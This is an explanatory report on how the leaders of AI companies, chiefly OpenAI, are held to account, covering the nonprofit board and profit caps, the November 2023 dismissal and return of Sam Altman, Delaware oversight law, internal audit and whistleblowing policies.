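# Holding the leaders of AI companies to account: nonprofit boards, internal records and whistleblowing

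## How a nonprofit came to control an AI company, and what happened in November 2023

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, and a nonprofit still controls it. The nonprofit's directors can dismiss the chief executive, and the law requires them to use that power for the public mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In November 2023 the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned to the job five days later. A lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, later made internal messages and sworn testimony public, so this attempt to hold the head of an AI company to account has left more evidence than most.

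### Boards, shareholders and missions

In an ordinary company, shareholders own the business and elect a board of directors. The board appoints a chief executive to run the company day to day, and can dismiss that person. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act with care and loyalty. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains that the kind of organisation determines to whom they owe it. Directors of an ordinary company owe the duty to its shareholders, who can defend their interests with votes and lawsuits. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors owe the duty to the charity's purposes.

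That leaves a nonprofit board unusually free. No investor can vote its members out for putting the mission ahead of profit. According to the same chapter, if they neglect the mission, typically only the directors themselves and the state attorney general can sue. The court in Musk's case, however, also let him sue as a donor.

A public benefit corporation is closer to an ordinary company, with shareholders and no limit on profit. But under Delaware law its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its founding certificate. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) points out that the statute gives the public benefit no particular weight and leaves the balancing to the board. Anthropic, a rival AI company, has this form. OpenAI's business adopted it in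 October 2025 and remains under the nonprofit's control, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

From 2019 until then, OpenAI used a structure it had devised itself, the capped-profit company. Investors could earn up to a fixed limit, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit.

### From donations to investors

Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., in December 2015. The federal court's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* in Musk's lawsuit, available on FindLaw, gives a mostly undisputed account of events. The founders wanted someone other than Google to develop AGI, and they agreed that OpenAI would not exist "for the private gain of any person". Musk and Altman became co-chairs.

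Donors funded OpenAI's first years. OpenAI (2024) reports $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk, plus computing credits and discounts, including at least $50 million each from Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter in which legal scholars, nonprofit representatives and former employees opposed OpenAI's later restructuring plan, gives a slightly lower total of $130.5 million. According to the court, Musk gave about $38 million, some of it as office rent.

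Donations were not enough for the research the founders wanted to do, because the most capable models needed more and more computing power. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, used over 17,000 times as much as GPT-1 had two years earlier, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter defending the company's history and plans to California's attorney general. The founders had foreseen the problem in 2017 but could not agree on how to solve it. Brockman, Altman and Sutskever appeared to favour a for-profit affiliate, while Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla. Musk left the board in February 2018. By 2019 OpenAI estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, more than seventy times what donors had given in cash.

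In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which could sell stakes to investors and give stakes to employees. Altman later said that OpenAI had needed "some of the benefits of capitalism, but not too much". OpenAI (2019) described several safeguards. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Investors and employees signed papers accepting that OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles, came before their financial stake. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes at one time, and those who did could not vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The first round raised a little over $100 million from investors including Khosla Ventures, a venture capital firm, and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, who sat on the nonprofit's board. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July, about seven times the nonprofit's total cash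 donations.

According to the court's order, OpenAI also transferred "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property, and all its employees, to the for-profit. OpenAI's letter says the nonprofit received fair value in return, through a capped stake priced by an independent valuation and a claim on everything above the caps. From then on, the nonprofit had a right to govern and a claim on future profits, but the researchers, code and models were in a company that the chief executive ran.

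### The profit cap in figures

The often-quoted cap of "100 times the investment" applied only to the first round. Fortune (2019) reported at the time that Microsoft was not part of that round and that later investors would have different caps. *Info on OpenAI's “profit cap”*, a short correction posted on the forum reader GreaterWrong, makes the same point and adds that OpenAI negotiated each cap with each investor. It suggests calling OpenAI a company that tends to negotiate profit caps rather than a "capped-profit company". The figures in the court's order support this account.

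| Microsoft's investment | Amount | Initial ceiling on what it could collect | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion | 6 |

Microsoft could collect up to $20 billion in profits on its first $1 billion investment (first row), and nothing after that. Its $10 billion investment in 2023 was initially capped at $60 billion. The multiple had dropped from twenty to six, consistent with OpenAI's 2019 prediction that later investors would get lower multiples, but the maximum profit had tripled. The caps on all three investments totaled $92 billion.

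Investors and employees had their own caps on returns, and the company had to meet the partnership's overall cap before sharing residual returns with the nonprofit. The court order puts that overall cap "north of $250 billion". If it was exactly $250 billion, total payouts of $100 billion would leave no residual, $300 billion would leave $50 billion, and $1 trillion would leave $750 billion, or three-quarters of the total. For comparison, investors in October 2024 valued all of OpenAI at $157 billion. The nonprofit also had a capped stake that could have paid it something earlier, but the large public share of the profits depended on success far beyond anything the company had achieved.

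OpenAI's leaders did expect success on that scale. Altman said in 2020 that AGI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that no single group of investors should have that. Compared with such value, even $250 billion is small. The weaker point is a term OpenAI accepted in 2023, under which Microsoft's $60 billion ceiling would rise by 20 percent a year from January 2025, so that it would restrain Microsoft only if the profits arrived early. If the first increase came that month and the increases compounded, the ceiling reached $72 billion in 2025 and would have passed $100 billion in January 2027 if the restructuring of October 2025 had not removed the caps.

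### Who owned OpenAI in 2023, and who controlled it

The 2023 investment went into a new entity, OpenAI Global, LLC, and by then the structure had four levels. Fan and Nguyen and TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describe them in much the same way:

1. OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit, stood at the top, and its board governed everything below.
2. OpenAI GP LLC, which the nonprofit wholly owned, exercised that control over the for-profit entities.
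3. A holding company pooled the stakes of the nonprofit, the employees and various investors.
4. OpenAI Global, LLC was the capped-profit company itself. The holding company owned most of it, and Microsoft had a minority economic interest.

A stake at the third or fourth level gave its holder a share of the profits but no say in who ran the company. Microsoft, by far the largest financier, had no vote on the nonprofit's board. The board also decided when OpenAI had achieved AGI, and Microsoft's licences did not cover AGI technology.

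Whether Microsoft nevertheless had influence over OpenAI is disputed. It supplied OpenAI's computing power, under an agreement that at first made it the exclusive cloud provider, and Fan and Nguyen note that much of its investment took the form of cloud computing purchases instead of cash. In 2020 Musk wrote publicly that Microsoft had "essentially captured" OpenAI. Notes from a meeting of Microsoft executives that October contain the phrase "we are effectively owning", which the court presumes refers to OpenAI. In its letter, OpenAI answers that Microsoft never controlled the company and that the two negotiated every arrangement at arm's length. That is correct as a description of the legal position, but it does not settle how well OpenAI could have managed without Microsoft's computers and money.

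The structure also had critics inside the company. In February 2022 Altman shared with Microsoft plans to reorganise OpenAI. One stated objective was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk", meaning the risk that a charity ends up serving private interests. OpenAI did not make that change before 2023. In May 2023 Altman testified to Congress that the nonprofit's control, the profit caps and a board with an independent majority kept OpenAI focused on its long-term mission.

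An independent director neither works for the company nor has a financial interest in it that could sway their judgment. By November 2023 such directors no longer had a majority on the board. Hoffman had left that March to avoid potential conflicts with his other investments. Of the six directors, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, the chief scientist, worked for OpenAI. The three who did not were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology executive; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Even the independence of these three was open to argument. Fan and Nguyen observe that D'Angelo's company was building a chat platform that competed with OpenAI, though he has described the two as collaborators. They also question whether McCauley's and Toner's ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest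 in AI risk, influenced their decisions.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board removed Altman as chief executive and director, and removed Brockman as a director. The board publicly alleged that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered it in exercising its responsibilities. Altman later said the decision left him "super confused" and "super caught off guard". Brockman, whom the board had meant to keep as president, resigned the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took over for two days before the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. By then investors and employees were pressing for Altman's return. Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group, and nearly all of OpenAI's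 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated the two men and resigned. Sutskever, who had taken part in the removal, wrote that he deeply regretted it. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return as chief executive under a new board, on which D'Angelo was the only member of the old one. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

### What a check on a leader needs

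Holding a chief executive to account requires information about what that person is doing, the legal authority to act on it, and the ability to make a decision hold. OpenAI's directors had the authority, because no shareholder could overrule them, but their decision did not hold. Their main complaint was that they could not rely on what the chief executive told them, which makes it hard for a board to judge anything else.

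*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* traces that last failure to OpenAI's design. OpenAI had shielded its board from shareholders, but it had also given large stakes in future profits to its employees and its main supplier, whom it most needed to keep. In its letter, OpenAI rejects the idea that employees backed Altman for the money, saying that there is "zero support" for the claim and no reason to doubt that their support was genuine. The employees' motives matter for how one judges them, but they made little difference to the directors, who could not have pursued the mission if the staff had left, whatever the reason.

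By contrast, an employee with a concern usually starts with some of the information but none of the authority. The next sections cover the three requirements in the order a director or an employee meets them, beginning with a board's formal powers.

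## Working out what power the board has over the chief executive

Before directors act against a chief executive, they need to know their legal duties and what kind of vote a dismissal takes. At OpenAI, both depend on Delaware law, because the founders incorporated the nonprofit there, and on the nonprofit's bylaws, its internal rules on meetings and votes. Those rules made it easy to dismiss Altman once a majority of directors agreed. But Sutskever, who had considered dismissing him for at least a year, has testified that it did not seem feasible until several directors left the board.

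### What directors owe a nonprofit

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers had hired as an expert, told jurors in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that directors must serve a nonprofit with care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Care means informing oneself properly before deciding. Loyalty means putting the organisation's interests ahead of one's own. Fidelity to mission means keeping the organisation to the purposes in its founding documents. Some lawyers fold that last duty into the other two. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) names only care and loyalty, and describes directors' duties as owed to the nonprofit "in light of its charitable purposes".

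OpenAI's founding certificate, from December 2015, defines the nonprofit's purpose loosely. The certificate is included in the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) that the nonprofit filed with California's attorney general, and it gives the specific purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology that will benefit the public. It rules out private gain and makes a qualified promise to open-source the technology, but it does not mention safety. A director who thinks that skipping a safety review betrays the mission therefore has to rely partly on other documents, such as the agreement that investors in the for-profit signed. That agreement, quoted by Aprill and colleagues, defines the mission as ensuring that "safe" AGI is developed and benefits everyone.

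Schizer also distinguished overseeing a nonprofit from managing it. Officers and employees run the organisation, he said, and the board makes sure they are fulfilling its mission. Choosing and evaluating the chief executive is an especially important part of the board's oversight, and it may properly dismiss one who it finds is not advancing the mission. OpenAI's bylaws divided the work the same way. The board held all the corporation's powers but could delegate them, and the chief executive ran the business "subject to control of the Board".

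Toner described the 2023 decision in these terms, writing that month that it was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company" and denying that a wish to slow OpenAI's work had motivated it. Aprill and colleagues, relying on press reports in January 2024, concluded that if those reports were right, the directors had acted responsibly, whether or not their assessment of Altman was correct. On this view, a board can justify removing a chief executive if it can no longer tell whether the executive's decisions serve the mission, even if no director can show that a particular product decision was bad.

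### How much oversight the law demands

Delaware's courts have worked out the least a board must do mostly in cases where shareholders sued directors after a disaster. The starting point is *Caremark* (1996), which involved a health care company that had paid about $250 million after an investigation into, among other things, illegal payments to doctors for referring patients. Shareholders blamed the board for not noticing. The judge approved a modest settlement, but wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for informing them whether the company is obeying the law. The Delaware Supreme Court later adopted the rule in two parts. Directors are liable if they make no real attempt to set up such a system, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. Carelessness is not enough to make them liable, and shareholders rarely win these cases.

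*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) strengthened the rule. Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream, and three people died after eating products contaminated with listeria. According to the shareholders' complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no schedule for discussing food safety and no requirement that managers report on it, and managers had not passed alarming test results on to the board. The company answered that it had safety manuals and government inspections. The Delaware Supreme Court still let the suit proceed, because managers handled those things and the directors had to make their own effort to monitor food safety, the risk most central to the business.

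In January 2023, ten months before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, a Delaware judge extended the duty to officers. Shareholders of McDonald's had accused its head of human resources of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The judge held that officers must also watch for trouble, usually within their own area, and report serious warnings upward. Because a chief executive's area is the whole company, the ruling means that chief executives have a legal duty to keep the board informed of serious dangers, though a court would hold an officer liable only for acting in bad faith.

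None of the three companies was a nonprofit. The reasoning probably applies to nonprofits too, because Delaware has no separate statute for them and, as Aprill and colleagues point out, forms them under its business corporation law. It is less clear what a nonprofit AI board would have to monitor. Courts have applied the duty mainly to breaches of law and have been reluctant to punish directors for misjudging business risks. In 2023 few laws governed the release of an AI model, so a board that never asked about safety testing could have argued that it had not overlooked any breach of the law.

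A charity's directors have a weaker version of that defence. Aprill and colleagues cite a Delaware ruling that a charitable corporation may not divert its property from its purposes, so a serious departure from the mission is a legal wrong. One can then argue that safety was as central to OpenAI as food safety was to Blue Bell. This is an argument by analogy, and it is weaker because the certificate does not mention safety.

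The oversight cases concern when directors are liable for doing too little. They do not require a board to prove misconduct before it dismisses someone, but they make it risky for directors to notice a problem and do nothing about it. OpenAI's 2016 bylaws protected directors who relied "in good faith" on reports from officers, but a director who has come to believe those reports are unreliable will find it hard to claim that protection.

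### Removing an officer and removing a director

In November 2023 Altman was both an officer and a director. As chief executive, he ran the company under authority delegated by the board. As a director, he had one of the six votes on the board that supervised him. A chief executive who is dismissed but remains a director can still attend board meetings, inspect the books and vote on a successor. A person can also be an officer without being a director. The board removed Brockman as a director but intended to keep him as president, and Altman returned as chief executive several months before he regained his board seat.

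Under the 2016 bylaws, officers and directors could lose their positions with or without cause, that is, whether or not there was a specific ground such as misconduct or a serious failure in the job. An officer's employment contract might add rights, usually to money, but the officer served "at the pleasure of the Board". The bylaws therefore did not require the board to allege that Altman had been less than candid, or to give any other reason for dismissing him.

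The voting procedures for the two positions differed more. The bylaws made every director a "member" of the nonprofit, and only the members could elect or remove directors. They could do so without a meeting or advance notice if a majority of all the members signed a written consent, on paper or electronically. The 2015 certificate conflicts with the bylaws because it says the corporation has no members. This may have had little practical effect, since Delaware law treats whoever elects the directors as the members when the documents don't specify who the members are.

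Dismissing an officer was a decision for the board, and the board could make it in two ways:

1. At a meeting, a majority of the directors present could decide, provided that at least half the board plus one or, with an odd number, more than half attended. Any two directors could call a meeting, but every director had to receive at least 48 hours' notice by telephone or electronic message.
2. Without a meeting, every director had to consent in writing.

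Holding a meeting and acting by unanimous written consent are both awkward when the officer is also a director, because he receives notice of the meeting and the consent needs his signature. But directors with a majority could get around this by removing him from the board first. Four of the six directors could have signed a consent, as members, removing Altman and Brockman from the board. Those four would then have made up the whole board, and could have dismissed Altman as chief executive by unanimous written consent a minute later, with no warning to anyone outside the group.

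Fortune (2023) reported that Brockman, who chaired the board, had not known about the meeting to dismiss Altman. If it was an ordinary board meeting under the 2016 rules, the lack of notice to Brockman would have been a defect, unless the four directors had already removed him by written consent.

These rules date from 4 January 2016, and OpenAI had probably changed some of them by 2023. They limit the board to seven directors, yet it had eight by 2019, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, and nine in early 2023. Only the members could amend the bylaws, so the directors who used the rules could also change them. The restructuring of October 2025 gave the nonprofit's board the power to appoint and remove the directors of the new public benefit corporation, under an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025). At Anthropic,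 a trust can choose most of the directors.

A board with the legal power to dismiss a chief executive may still use it incompetently. Trial witnesses accused OpenAI's board of following bad legal advice in 2023, but experts interviewed for *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) thought poor governance was the more likely explanation.

### Counting the votes

Under the 2016 rules, a majority meant a majority of the directors in office, so each resignation could change the number of votes required. In early 2023 the nine directors were the six who remained that November plus Reid Hoffman, the technology investor Shivon Zilis and the former Republican congressman Will Hurd. A majority was five votes, so if Altman and Brockman opposed a removal, its supporters needed five of the other seven directors.

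The table shows how the departures changed this for the four directors who eventually acted: D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner.

| Directors in office | Votes needed | Extra votes the four would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 8 | 5 | 1 |
| 7 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 |

With nine directors (first row), the four would have had to persuade Hoffman, Zilis or Hurd. Once any two of those three had left, the four had enough votes on their own. The third departure removed the last outsider whose vote the four would have had to guess, though it did not further reduce the number of votes they needed.

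Removing Altman required four of the board's six votes. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, the three directors who did not work for OpenAI, therefore needed a vote from one of the company's executives, and Sutskever gave them his. If any of the four had changed their mind beforehand, the removal would have failed.

In a deposition (an interview under oath before trial) on 1 October 2025, OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about a press report that he had been waiting for the right board dynamics to replace Altman. Sutskever confirmed it and said the condition was "that the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam". He said this came about through a series of rapid departures, for different reasons. He would not use the word "planning" for what he had been doing before then, "because it didn't seem feasible". He gave similar evidence at the trial in May 2026, testifying that he had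 been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

This supports the view that the dismissal was not a sudden reaction to a single event. But a critic could say that Sutskever had favoured removal long before he assembled his evidence, and was waiting for the votes. Neither reading shows whether the concerns were justified. His testimony does show that the board's ability to check its chief executive depended on who happened to have resigned. The BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* noted that a board of six was already unusually small for a company reportedly worth $80 billion.

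Four votes could also remove any of the other directors. In October 2023 Toner published an article that Sutskever thought praised Anthropic. He testified that he and Altman had discussed her leaving the board, and that he had at one point expressed support for it. If Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had all voted to remove her, they would have been one vote short. The four directors could also have lost their majority if the empty seats had been filled, since a board of eight would again have needed five votes.

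### What nonprofit boards customarily do

Schizer testified about boards' general duties and about what boards normally do when a chief executive withholds information. He had studied how nonprofits work and had run one with more than a thousand employees for three years. Because an expert witness does not decide what happened, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Schizer what a board should do if the jury found certain assumed facts to be true.

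One assumption was that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer answered that a board cannot accept such conduct, even if the model turns out to be safe, because safety is a core part of OpenAI's mission and a board needs complete and reliable information from its chief executive. His answer is a persuasive description of good practice, but it depends on a disputed premise. Sutskever, whose memo to the directors had raised the episode, said in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to.

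Molo spent much of his time on whether the nonprofit had got fair value in its deals. Schizer said the nonprofit had given up significant value in both Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 and the 2025 restructuring, without adequately assessing what it received in return.

Randall Jackson, cross-examining for OpenAI, began with the expertise of Schizer, who knew little about AI and could not value OpenAI's intellectual property. Schizer replied that he did not need to understand the technology to know what a nonprofit board is responsible for. He was charging $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 so far. In The Verge's live coverage of the trial (Field and Lopatto, 2026), Elizabeth Lopatto thought these attacks weak but found a later line of questions more effective. OpenAI's lawyer listed the income of Schizer's own university, Columbia, including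 about $2 billion from hospital operations and more than $1 billion in tuition fees, and asked whether it was therefore straying from its mission.

Jackson's main point was that the nonprofit's stake in the business was worth about $200 billion. He asked whether a lack of money kept OpenAI from pursuing any part of its mission. Schizer answered that it could have had more. The exchange bears on whether the nonprofit made good bargains, but the nonprofit's wealth does not show whether its directors could supervise the chief executive.

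OpenAI had also lined up three professors of its own, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v. Altman* (2026), and Musk's lawyers had asked the judge to allow only one expert on nonprofits. Two of the professors, Daniel Hemel of New York University and John Coates of Harvard, testified on the last day of evidence, Local News Matters reported. Hemel had found that 92 percent of the 100 largest American charities had for-profit subsidiaries. Most of the nonprofits he examined had less control over their subsidiaries than OpenAI's nonprofit had over its own. Coates said that Schizer's evidence was repeatedly wrong and that some of Schizer's opinions about the deals had no quantitative analysis behind them.

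These answers weaken Schizer's claims about money the most. Hemel's comparison even supports the case for a strong board, since it implies that OpenAI's nonprofit is better placed than most to control its subsidiary. The bylaws directly support Schizer's simpler claim that a nonprofit board may fire a chief executive it cannot rely on for information. The jury sided with OpenAI on Musk's claims, and the judge dismissed them, but those claims concerned the charity's assets and who had profited from them, not whether the board had been entitled to fire Altman.

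### Who can hold the directors to account

Nobody owns a nonprofit, so OpenAI's directors had no shareholders to answer to. The directors were also the nonprofit's members, who had the votes that shareholders would have in a company, so they elected one another every year. The Economist's description of the board as "answerable only to itself" is accurate about elections, but the board also answered to the state.

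Delaware's attorney general can act to protect a charity's assets and to make its directors perform their duties. Aprill and colleagues expected little from this because they considered Delaware "remarkably hands-off" in regulating nonprofits. California's attorney general may also be able to protect charitable assets there, because OpenAI does so much of its business in the state, but only Delaware has authority over questions such as who sits on the board. The federal tax authority can check that a charity still has a valid charitable purpose, but it is much less concerned with whether that is the purpose the founders chose. A charity can report a change of purpose on its annual tax form.

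Private lawsuits are difficult too. Aprill and colleagues thought that directors who had lost their seats might be able to sue those who remained. But they also noted that Delaware lets only a charity's members sue on its behalf (a derivative suit), and under OpenAI's 2016 bylaws a director's membership ended immediately on leaving the board. So McCauley and Toner would probably have been in a stronger legal position as an outvoted minority on the board than after resigning. A court can authorise someone else to sue, but rarely does, and Musk's suit as a donor was an exception.

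Investors had no formal way to discipline the board, but they could put pressure on it. Fortune pointed out in the days after the dismissal that they might withhold future funding, depending on the terms of their deals, and that Microsoft could withhold the computing power that OpenAI's technology ran on.

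## Getting information that the chief executive does not control

Outside directors work part-time, and most of what they know about a company comes from the executives they supervise. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, calls this a principal-agent problem. The board is legally responsible for overseeing risk, but the executives deal with the risks every day and may tell directors what they think the board wants to hear. McCauley described the same weakness at OpenAI in testimony that the jury in Musk's lawsuit heard in May 2026. OpenAI's structure relied on the company's leaders to keep the board informed. The directors came to have "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", The Mendocino Voice reported.

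### What the directors say they were not told

Toner gave three examples on a podcast, The TED AI Show, in May 2024. According to Fortune (2024), she said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright.

For example, Toner said that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned about it on Twitter. Altman replied that week that he strongly disagreed with her recollection. He described ChatGPT as a low-key research preview of a model that was already available, and said he had talked to the board about release plans. Both accounts could be true, since the board could have discussed release plans in general without being told that ChatGPT was about to launch.

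Toner also said that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* quotes her as saying that he was meanwhile "constantly" claiming to have no financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI has said it put the fund in Altman's name to get started quickly and always meant this to be temporary. He gave up control of the fund in 2024. OpenAI's explanation makes it less likely that he was hiding a source of profit, but it doesn't establish whether he told the directors.

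Toner's most serious example for a board with a safety mission was that Altman had repeatedly given inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well the processes worked or what needed to change. Bret Taylor, who became the board's chair after Altman's return, responded to Toner's interview as a whole by saying that an independent review had concluded that the dismissal was "not based on concerns regarding product safety or security", according to Slashdot's *Ex-OpenAI Director Says Board Learned of ChatGPT Launch on Twitter*. He added that over 95 percent of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. Neither point contradicts Toner, because directors can lose confidence in someone's account of a safety process without believing that any product is dangerous, and most employees had no way of knowing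 what Altman had told the board.

Toner said she could not share all her examples, and she gave her account as a director who had lost the dispute. McCauley was on the same side, though she testified under oath. She described resistance to oversight, lies, "repeated crisis events" and complaints from senior leaders. Her testimony supports the general charge more than it supports the particular examples Toner gave.

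The examples call for different remedies. A list of planned releases, sent to directors by the staff who run them, would have included ChatGPT. Yearly declarations of interests, checked against public filings, could have revealed the fund. Neither would have helped with the safety processes, because the board was receiving information about them and needed someone else to tell it whether that information was accurate.

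### Hearing from other people

The easiest remedy is for outside directors to meet without executives. American stock exchanges require listed companies to hold such sessions regularly, but OpenAI was not listed. In November 2023 it had three outside directors, one fewer than the 2016 bylaws required for a formal meeting, though they could still compare notes informally. Comparing notes can reveal that a chief executive has told two directors different things, but not what he has kept to himself. Private sessions can also arouse suspicion, which is a good reason to hold one at every board meeting, whether or not anything seems wrong.

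A board can also have the heads of safety and legal affairs report to it directly as well as to the chief executive. They know far more than any outside director, and the board can ask them about a problem before it becomes a crisis. But if the chief executive alone decides their pay and promotion, they have good reason to soften what they tell the board. For them to speak frankly, the board needs a say in hiring and dismissing them. The arrangement can make it harder for a chief executive to run the company, because an executive who loses an argument can take it to the directors. Senior leaders at OpenAI brought their concerns to the board, according to McCauley.

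Managers can also discourage such contact. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, alleges that the company retaliated against him for raising concerns. In *OpenAI #8*, Zvi Mowshowitz infers from Aschenbrenner's account that the human resources department saw the board as hostile and deliberately kept important information from it. OpenAI said it dismissed Aschenbrenner mainly for leaking information in a document he had shared with outside researchers. The inference relies on one side's account of an employment dispute, but directors should check for the risk it describes.

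Exit interviews reach people who no longer depend on the chief executive for promotion. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for AGI, left OpenAI at the end of 2024 after learning that the company would dissolve her team. She told the jury in 2026 that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on products, and that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked their predecessors' safety experience. A director who interviews people as they leave can hear such concerns while there is still time to act on them. But people who leave may be bitter, still own a stake in the company or have signed a promise not to criticise it. The interviews are also of little use to the board if human resources conducts them and passes nothing on.

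Anonymous hotlines are for employees who plan to stay at the company. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, explain that some employees would otherwise keep quiet, especially if their own supervisor is part of the problem. They also explain that managers dislike hotlines because anonymous reports may replace honest conversations, an employee who expects to lose their job may file a frivolous complaint to gain legal protection, and opponents in a lawsuit may demand the records. OpenAI opened its anonymous line in April 2024, five months after the board dismissed Altman, according to its *Raising Concerns Policy*. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that OpenAI cited the hotline that June, when current and former employees called for better whistleblower protection.

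### Internal and outside auditors

All these channels depend on somebody deciding to speak, whereas an internal audit team looks for problems itself. The team works inside the company but reports to the board, usually to a committee of directors, and checks whether the company's risk management works. According to Schuett, a chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, while the head of internal audit tells the board how far it can trust that assessment.

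Schuett found no public sign that any developer of the most advanced models had such a team, and proposed that they set them up. Auditors could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether a company follows its own safety framework, the policy that sets out when it must hold back a model. They could also receive reports from whistleblowers. This proposal comes closest to addressing Toner's complaint about the safety processes. An auditor could have checked at the time whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through a safety review, which was still disputed in court years later.

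Schuett also sees three weaknesses. First, audits slow things down. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors might have found flaws that delayed the release by weeks or months more. Second, senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are supposed to be independent of them. Third, few people understand both auditing and advanced AI. He doubts that anyone can tell whether internal audit would have changed what happened at OpenAI in 2023.

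*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes what internal auditors would examine. Testing a model's behaviour gives the most direct information about dangerous capabilities, but it needs scarce specialists, and the results go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards. Auditing the systems around the model, such as access controls and monitoring, costs less. Auditing governance, meaning how the company approves releases and passes warnings upward, costs the least, and its findings stay valid longest. A board that doubts its chief executive's reports should probably start with governance, even though such an audit reveals little about the model itself.

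Deciding how often to audit is harder. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major model appears about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would happen only once every three releases. They suggest auditing different subjects at different intervals. They also see advantages in having an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists, because the company can then limit who sees its most sensitive information. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires companies that sign it to make someone responsible for assessing how they manage severe risks and to report the results to the board, but they can choose who does the work.

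Outside auditors are harder for a chief executive to influence because their careers don't depend on anyone in the company. Companies already hire outsiders such as METR and Apollo Research to test models for dangerous capabilities or deception, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone from outside checks how the companies govern themselves. An outside auditor still depends on the client for access and the next contract. If the chief executive's staff choose the firm, set the questions and receive the answers, the board gains little, so the audit committee should do all three itself.

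### Where a report about the chief executive goes

On paper, several AI companies already let staff report on their leaders. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Musk's xAI each said that their whistleblowing staff could investigate senior management and hire outside experts without anyone's approval. These are the companies' own descriptions, and what they have published is less definite.

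According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI was the first large AI company to publish a whistleblowing policy. In that first version, the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), OpenAI stated that it escalated certain kinds of concern directly to the board's Audit Committee. The current version, the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dates from 12 January 2026 and treats misconduct and safety separately.

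OpenAI employees can report misconduct to a manager, human resources, the legal department or the Compliance team, or through an anonymous line that Compliance runs. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who gathers evidence and takes the findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on an outcome. OpenAI "may" notify the Audit Committee, depending on how serious the allegations are. For a safety concern, Compliance consults experts and can refer the matter to senior leaders, an internal advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI does not consider this process a formal investigation.

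A report about Altman can therefore bypass him, but OpenAI does not promise that it will. The conflict check should keep him from handling the case, but the policy has no separate procedure for complaints about the chief executive. It is also unclear who the appropriate manager would be, since only the directors are above him. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that staff could report to a board member or committee, yet the 2026 list of suggested recipients includes no director.

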